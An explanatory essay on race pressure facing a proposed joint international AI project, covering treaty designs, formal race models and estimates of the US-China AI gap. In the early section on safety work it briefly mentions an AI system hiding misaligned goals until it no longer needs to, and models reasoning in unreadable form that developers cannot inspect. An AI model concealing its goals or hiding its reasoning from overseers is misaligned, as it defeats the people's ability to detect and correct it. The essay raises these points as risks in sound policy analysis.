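# Race pressure on a joint AI project from countries, companies and secret programs outside it

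## What a joint AI project promises and who would be left outside

In a joint AI project, several countries would develop advanced AI through one shared effort and agree not to build the most capable systems anywhere else. Proposals often borrow from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters hope above all that such a project would stop its members from racing each other. How much of the race it would end depends on which states, companies and groups stay outside, and on how quickly they could build comparable systems.

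### What it takes to build a frontier system

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Reaching it takes specialized chips, data, skilled researchers, good methods and a great deal of electricity. The central step is the training run, in which thousands of chips process huge quantities of text and other data, often for months. This gradually adjusts the billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) that determine what the model does. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. A common unit for it is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

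The amount of computation used to train AI models has grown quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the company's 2019 model, GPT-2.

Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI because so few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the leading chips in the United States, and TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, according to Belfield, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59.

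Methods are much harder to contain than chips. A researcher can publish a better training technique or take it to a new employer without anything passing through customs. Such improvements add up to algorithmic progress, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. An outsider can therefore become more capable over time even if it never gets another chip.

### Why rivals cut corners, and what merging changes

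Safety work takes time as well as money. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, compares it with car safety in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car, and safety work may similarly require an AI developer to halt, reassess, or restart a training run with a different design. Kokotajlo adds that ordinary testing will miss some failures, because a capable system with the wrong goals might hide those goals until it no longer needed to.

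Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work, or to move faster, because a rival might get there first. A developer with a rival close behind loses some of its lead with every delay. Current models, for example, work through hard problems in written steps, which developers can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in an unreadable internal form might perform better. A company that suspects a competitor of building such a model has a reason to build one first, even if everyone at both companies would rather keep the reasoning readable.

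The stakes rise sharply if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up as a result, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Developers could then move quickly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially any economically useful task a person can, to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. Forethought is a research group that studies this transition, and its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) identifies the stretch between human-level and superintelligent AI as the crucial time to slow down or pause. A competitor would also be most tempted to keep going during that stretch.

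If three AI companies are level with each other, any one that stops for six months to fix a safety problem will fall six months behind the other two. All three might prefer a general pause and still never take one. If they merged into a joint project, none would fall behind the others by stopping, and the remaining pressure to hurry would come from rivals outside the project.

The strength of that reason depends on the project's lead, which is the time an outsider would need, at its own pace, to reach what the project can do today. If the strongest outsider is ten months behind, the project can stop for six months and restart four months ahead, but if it stops for twelve, the outsider passes it. Counting on all ten months is optimistic, since the outsider might speed up, find more chips or steal the project's model. The usable lead is the part the project can spend on caution before the strongest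 outsider catches up.

So merging ends the race only if nobody outside can overtake the joint project during the time that caution takes. People disagree widely about how long that is. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sees great value even in pauses of a few months each. Kokotajlo expects the safety problems to take more than a year to solve, and is not sure that a decade would be enough.

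Forethought pointed out in 2024 that if a bigger lead means less racing, speeding up now can make it possible to slow down later. MacAskill accepts this and suggests that a joint project should fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. AGI would arrive sooner, and its developers would have more freedom to stop and start.

Both halves of the argument face good objections. Teams inside the project may still compete with each other. Regulation might have eased the race between separate companies anyway, and separate companies do useful things, such as scrutinizing each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. A Western merger could also prompt China to merge its own developers, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project. And if politicians present the merger as the way to beat China,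 they will find it awkward to pause once they are ahead.

Forethought concluded that centralizing would have an unclear effect on racing between the United States and China, and was probably bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. MacAskill's later note tentatively favors an international version, with growing doubts. It seems fairly safe to say that members would race each other less in one project than in several. The effect on racing with outsiders is much less certain, because the merger itself may change how fast they move.

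### Three ways to draw the boundary

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", Belfield's allied partnership and the AI Futures Project's Plan A differ in who could join and in how they would prevent frontier training elsewhere.

| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | US and allied democracies, with leading chip and AI companies | US and China |
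| Place of China | May join later | Outside | Founder |
| Who trains frontier models | Companies under contract to the project | The partnership and its private partners | Existing companies, in monitored data centers |
| Limit on other training | Members need approval above 10^27 FLOP | No ban, but the newest chips go to the partnership | Shared ceiling on capability, which both governments verify |

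MacAskill proposes as founders the Five Eyes, five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, lets members train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is fifty times GPT-4's training compute. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take between nine and ten months to reach it. The project can change the threshold, and would have to lower it because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a dangerous system requires.

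The treaty invites China to join, but on terms it would probably dislike. The United States holds 52 percent of the votes, the other founders hold 15 percent, and latecomers can buy up to 23 percent. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, so China could not block one on its own even if it bought every share open to latecomers. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, but this is a small concession compared with the limits on China's voting power.

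The model for a joint AI project is Intelsat, the satellite communications organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's early rules disallowed regional competitors and how it kept a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for more than a decade. Intelsat shows that a multinational monopoly can work, but it faced weak competition. European governments considered building their own system and realized that they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. An AI project that left China out would face a much more capable outsider than Intelsat did.

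Belfield would not invite China, calling a joint project with it "neither feasible nor desirable", chiefly because of the risk of espionage and theft. The partnership Belfield proposes would resemble the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost and private contractors do much of the work. It would not forbid anyone to train a frontier model, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to it, while private developers used the previous generation or joined. Belfield would start with an agreement, a pilot and a gradual increase in investment, and bring in the remaining private and national projects only after that, so the members' own companies would keep racing until then.

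The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) broke the news of the plan on July 9, 2026.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of new chips by telling designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. They then trace the existing chips, most of which sit in data centers too large and power-hungry to hide, and move nearly all of them into licensed sites that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models there. Both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability, and in the mid-2030s they hold it for years at about the level of the best human experts. Other countries join later and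 have little say.

Plan A leaves the companies separate. It also requires them to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though not the weights. This removes much of the reason to race, since competitors could read about any shortcut as soon as someone found it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that the plan covers monitoring in great detail but gives almost no detail on how the two governments would decide what to allow. When they disagree in the plan's story about AI that keeps learning after its release, their leaders bargain, threaten and yell until they reach a deal. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this is better than the present situation, and that better proposals are welcome. That is a fair reply, but a government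 that expects the bargaining to fail has a reason to prepare for a race, which brings race pressure back among the members themselves.

A proposal in Lawfare would have the American and Chinese governments put their AI investments into a single laboratory named OpenSeek. The laboratory would train a common base model and adapt it separately for each country.

### Two memberships and their outsiders

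Race pressure depends most on whether a design includes China. The United States and China have the leading AI developers and, with their close partners, the factories that make advanced chips. Astral Codex Ten makes the stronger claim that no other country can really do much with AI. The two main cases are therefore an allied project, which includes the United States and partner countries but not China, and a two-power project, which includes both the United States and China, either in one laboratory or under rules that they jointly verify. Belfield's partnership is an allied project, and so is MacAskill's unless China accepts the invitation. Plan A and OpenSeek are two-power projects.

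An allied project has to rely on its lead over China for time to be cautious. A two-power project gets that time from restraint that each side can check, and needs a lead only over everyone else. Because each side can check, neither has to worry about the other "cutting corners and racing ahead", as Planned Obsolescence puts it.

American policy currently points toward the allied case. In August 2026 Calcalist's *The U.S. is drawing a line in the global AI race*, citing Reuters, reported that Washington was preparing to make dozens of countries choose between China's AI framework and Pax Silica. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition with about two dozen members. It deals with supply chains and does not build AI, but an allied project could grow from a membership like this.

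An outsider is any state, company or group that develops AI outside the project's rules, openly or in secret. The largest would be a great power left out of the project. If the project is among the United States and its allies, that means China in practice. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute. Chinese laboratories are still close to the frontier, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic partly blames smuggled chips and the use of American compute through data centers abroad. A project that included both the United States and China would have no outsider of this size.

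A two-power project would at first leave out even Japan and the European Union. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut out its allies, they could pool Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts that they would do so, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection.

Some outsiders raise the pressure by releasing open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it afterward. Other outsiders use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain part of its ability. This may require only a customer account.

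A covert program is a frontier AI effort that its operators hide from other states. A non-member might run one, and so might a member that pretends to obey the rules. Covert programs are the central worry for a two-power project because its two signatories are the governments best able to cheat. Plan A assumes that the search for existing chips would miss about 1.5 percent of them.

Finally, companies and researchers can move. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by leaving them unregulated, and proposes denying those countries advanced chips. Researchers are harder to stop because the most valuable thing they take is their knowledge. The project may also drive some of them away. Protection against foreign spies could mean intrusive vetting, travel limits and work in cramped, windowless rooms, which Belfield expects to hurt recruitment and retention.

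## Deciding when an outside developer changes the project's choices

No joint project could include every developer, and most of those left out would be too far behind to affect how carefully the project worked. An outsider matters if it gives the project a reason to do less safety work. Several small mathematical models of AI races offer a fairly simple way to tell which outsiders can have this effect.

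### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

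Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins safely, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but every bit of safety lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. To beat a leader whose safety level is s, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower, the chance that its rushed system works, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).

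The follower has no reason to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is the gap divided by the enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.25 without being overtaken, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win only by dropping its own safety to 0.05, which would make winning worth 0.05 to it. Losing is worth the same, 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win at 0.3, which is much better than the 0.1 it would get by losing.

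The leader can maintain full safety only if the gap is at least as large as the enmity, which in this example means a gap of at least 0.8. Reducing the enmity to 0.2 would also make full safety possible.

Nobody knows how to measure real developers on this scale, and converting the gap into months of lead is a separate problem. A gap of 0.2 means the follower would have to give up 0.2 of safety to catch up. The ratio is still useful because it shows that a small lead may be enough against a developer that does not much mind losing, while a much larger one may be too little against a bitter rival.

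### More rivals and better information

When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader only has to worry about the developer in second place. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.7, with an enmity of 0.8. The leader can maintain a safety level of only about 0.06. If it merges with the second developer, and the merger adds nothing to its capability, its lead over the next rival grows to 0.3 and it can maintain a safety level of about 0.38. If it merges with the third developer instead, its lead and safety level stay the same. A joint project that takes in many weaker developers but leaves out its closest rival may therefore be able to raise its safety level very little.

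In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, the formula gives a 79 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 90 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. They found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

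A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also shows that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

More surprisingly, information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows neither capability would be taking a definite risk by doing so, for a slightly better chance of winning.

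This does not mean that a joint project should hide its progress. An actor that overestimates its rival, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did with Germany, may put too much into capability and too little into safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) notes that an actor that learns it is far behind may give up. In the paper's model, a race is usually safer when all sides know each other's capability than when each knows only its own. The exception is a race in which a small lead makes victory very likely. Armstrong's race is an extreme case of this exception, since the highest score always wins, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

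### When a developer that is behind gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a wider gap between two competitors sometimes makes a race more dangerous, which never happens in Armstrong's model. Their model has two states that learn about a technology over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

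The state that is behind must decide whether to deploy technology it does not fully understand. It waits if it could accept losing, or if its technology is too crude to have much chance of working. But if enmity is high and the technology might well work, it deploys early, because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at lower risk. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. The leader may then rush as well, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

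An outside developer can be most dangerous when it is moderately far behind the project. If the project pulls ahead of a hostile but cautious rival, the rival might become reckless, at least until the gap is so wide that it gives up.

Partial progress on safety can also make disaster more likely. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore lead both states to deploy and raise the overall chance of disaster. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying despite the risk, and in that case safer technology lowers the overall chance of disaster.

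A little experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Participants chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They were clearly more likely to choose it after their opponent had chosen it. Those who were behind also chose it more, but this result is weaker because it came from an exploratory analysis and was barely statistically significant in one version and not in another. People playing a short game for their own payoffs are also a poor stand-in for governments facing a shared disaster.

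### Where the assumptions could fail

The gap-over-enmity rule assumes that one developer wins and everyone else loses. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that winning would be so decisive. He argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because even a near-perfect missile defense would leave the weaker country other options, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. If he is right, a nuclear power has less to fear from coming second, and enmity should be lower.

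Enmity also falls if disaster looks worse. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. On Armstrong's scale, enmity is then W/(1 + C). In a winner-takes-all race, W is 1. If a disaster is only as bad as losing, C is 0 and enmity is 1. If C is 4, enmity drops to 0.2, and the gap of 0.2 that allowed so little safety earlier is now enough for full safety.

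Leaders may get these judgments wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Even if Fearon is right about deterrence, governments could still race as if losing meant ruin.

Armstrong's teams also choose only once, so none can catch up or respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race if this risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival never will. In between, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends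 on what each firm expects of the other.

In that middle range, the leader may do best to slow down and let the follower catch up, as long as both then continue at a safe pace. In one example, the leader's capability is 0.20 and the follower's is 0.10. If the follower would keep racing after it caught up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of about 1.5 percent. A project could therefore accept losing its whole lead to an outsider that would slow down too.

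Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder, because a firm has more to gain by breaking away if it can build in private for longer before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to a long race than Armstrong's result, since real developers can watch each other and react. The model is about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

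Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down, and at a fixed rate. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k instead of by 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(k × e). With the original gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, reducing k from 1 to 0.25 would let the leader be completely safe, as would making the lead four times as large.

For now, safety does seem to slow development. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, observed in 2025 that outside testing of new models lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. More efficient testing may explain some of that change. There is stronger evidence in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, where each company said it might relax its safeguards if others did.

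Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, acknowledge that rushing might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development, and that a country might do better by coming second and copying the first. Either outcome would weaken an outsider's reason to hurry.

Finally, the outsider may not want to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual argument that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham and colleagues worked out when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4, and a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 30 percent chance of being first instead of 50 percent. Accelerating against a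 cautious rival then raises a country's expected payoff by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If the expected harm from rushed development is less than 1.2, both countries accelerate.

If the harm is greater, neither has a reason to rush as long as the other holds back. But if one rushes, the other has a reason to rush too, so each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think superintelligence is this kind of trust problem. If it would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then the race itself risks a great-power war and a loss of control.

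In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that faces a reckless rival gains nothing from caution, because the harm is the same whether one side rushes or both do. That seems too pessimistic, since it should matter whether the developer that finishes first was careful. Roussel and colleagues make the risk depend on the winner's safety, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if the winner raced. Under their formulas, with a gap of 0.2, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4. The rival keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6.

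Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival races. The rival puts no race pressure on the leader, which has already chosen to be careful, but the rival could still win and cause a disaster. A joint project would need to deal with an outsider like this by some means other than hurrying.

### A test for race pressure

An outside developer puts race pressure on the project if it has both the means and the motive to finish first by taking fewer precautions. It has the means if dropping its precautions could put it ahead of the project while the project is as careful as it wants to be. A developer that is further behind may also have the means if a cruder system would have a real chance of working. A developer has the motive if it would rather risk a disaster than let the project win, and would keep racing even if the project slowed down.

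An outside developer should change the project's choices only if it is both close enough to compete and determined enough to trade safety for speed. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon, where Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up but Russia might. A small hostile state might be willing to take that risk but be too far behind for it to matter. The project can safely ignore outsiders that meet only one condition when it decides how fast to go, provided its leaders have judged them correctly. If the leaders wrongly believe that an outsider is close and determined, they will feel the same pressure as if it were true.

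## Measuring the lead over an excluded great power

China is the outsider most likely to be close enough to compete with an allied project. The American lead looks narrower on capability tests than in compute. On most tests in 2026, Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best American ones, while the United States had about nine times as much compute as China. A third measure, the speed of research, determines whether extra compute will turn a lead of a few months into a longer one.

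### Months behind on tests

The newest estimate is near the low end. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates when a closed American model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

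The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured larger gaps. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind.

CAISI estimates an ability, θ, for each model and a difficulty, δ, for each test question, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It assumes the odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − δ). It chose its nine tests before it knew the scores, and two of them were not public. On a public mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On a private test of translating programs into other languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public tests therefore probably make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, although CAISI is part of the US government,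 which has a stake in the result.

In July, Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a supposed US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, checked this against two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each test's difficulty much as CAISI does.

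The gap also varies by subject. Kimi K3 did worse at advanced mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. But it matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that directly speeds up AI research. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI also compared Kimi K3 with American models on hacking, but used only 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws.

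Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that "who leads in AI?" has no single answer, since one country's AI might solve harder mathematics problems while the other country uses AI in more factories. For a joint project, the lead in AI research matters most, because a rival that automates this research could catch up quickly.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is of very little use for measuring the lead in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave "around 3 percent" and also called it a record low, although Stanford's figure had already been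 lower. On a test where all the good models score above 90 percent, three points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

A gap in scores is easier to convert into months when the index rises steadily. The research organization Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 at about 155.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 161, a gap of a little under five months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

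### Looking back and looking forward

Most of these figures count the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, and ignore how far the leader has advanced since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Raschka's comparison with 368 points, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be counted as 93 days behind if Claude had scored 500.

A joint project's lead is forward-looking, since it depends on how long the follower still needs to catch up. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months. These estimates are much longer than the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, partly because Mythos Preview was a large jump. They are also less certain, since they depend on Chinese progress continuing at its past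 trend.

Public models may be a poor guide to what developers have in private. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models closed. If so, an open-weight comparison like Raschka's would overstate how far behind China is.

A gap in months is easier to understand when converted into the length of tasks that models can do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

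At that rate, a leader's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. A six-month lead is therefore about a threefold difference in time horizon. If the leader can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, the follower can do tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours.

| Comparison | Months behind | Leader's task length as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 1.8 |
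| Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 | 2.3 to 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3 on hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 | 4.7 |

The last column is a conversion, not a measurement of these models, and hacking skill may not grow at the same rate as software skill. The conversion also depends on how quickly AI is improving. If the doubling time fell to two months, a six-month gap would mean an eightfold difference, so a lead of a few months could matter much more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

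### The ratio of compute

Estimates of compute agree more closely than test results do. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for Forethought, puts the American compute advantage at about 9 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* earlier put it at about 10 to 1 and growing, and Anthropic cites a study's projection of about 11 to 1 if the US government tightens its restrictions.

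China makes a large number of AI chips, but each is much weaker than Nvidia's best. In April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) expected Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips during the year. Another Chinese firm, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, will be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage can fall even while Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

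China's main obstacle is manufacturing. Export controls prevent Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories must instead print each layer in several passes on older machines, which makes chips more expensive and causes more of them to fail. According to Chan, the factories aim to raise production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from 20,000 to 100,000 a year within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the more advanced machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Electricity is much less of a problem, since China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

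If Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, Nvidia's lead over Huawei is 25 to 1. The advantage over China is smaller, at 9 to 1, because Huawei is only one of several Chinese chipmakers and Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Chan reports that domestic chips made up about 41 percent of China's market in 2025, so most of the chips sold there were still foreign. The 9 to 1 advantage therefore depends on how many foreign chips China can get, and would probably grow if it could get fewer.

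Parrack puts the compute advantage of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. If this ratio and the national ratio of 9 to 1 count compute in the same way, the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times as large as the American laboratory's share. Because American compute is more spread out, an allied project could gain by merging. If its members pooled their chips and China did not, the project could raise its advantage over the leading Chinese laboratory from 3.5 to 1 toward 9 to 1 or more.

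### From compute to research speed

Nine times as many chips will make research less than nine times faster. The extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once and use more AI systems to help them, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as another might do research about 1.9 times faster if both had equally capable AI.

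If research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power a, then 3.5^a = 1.9. This gives an a of about 0.51, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A laboratory would need four times the compute to work twice as fast, and a 9-to-1 compute advantage would make research three times as fast.

This is a weak basis for a rule. One pair of numbers will fit a power law whatever the true relationship is, and Parrack offers the 1.9 only as a rough guess. If the 1.9 came from a formula that already assumed a square root, deriving the square root from it adds no evidence. The result is also sensitive to the guess. If the 3.5 to 1 advantage made research 1.5 times faster, the same method would give a speedup of 2 at 9 to 1, compared with 5 if it made research 2.5 times faster.

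Test results do not show American developers steadily progressing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones. At that rate, the time China needed to catch up would grow by about 0.9 months every month, or 11 months a year. Epoch AI's figures since 2023 show no growth close to that, and Bloomberg Intelligence found the gap narrowing. In scaling01's trends on the Epoch index, Anthropic gains 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gains 14.3. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot gain 16 and 13.8. Anthropic is therefore improving faster than both Chinese companies, but OpenAI is improving slightly more slowly than Z.ai.

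Chan emphasizes that Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, but efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps their rivals. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same efficiency improvement.

Another explanation is that the follower gets much of its progress from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China develops with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They would rather ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If most Chinese progress came from American work, a US slowdown would also slow China, and the project could pause for longer than the current gap suggests.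 If most of it was homegrown, China would continue at nearly the same speed. Chan thinks that distillation has limits and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations, so some of the progress would continue.

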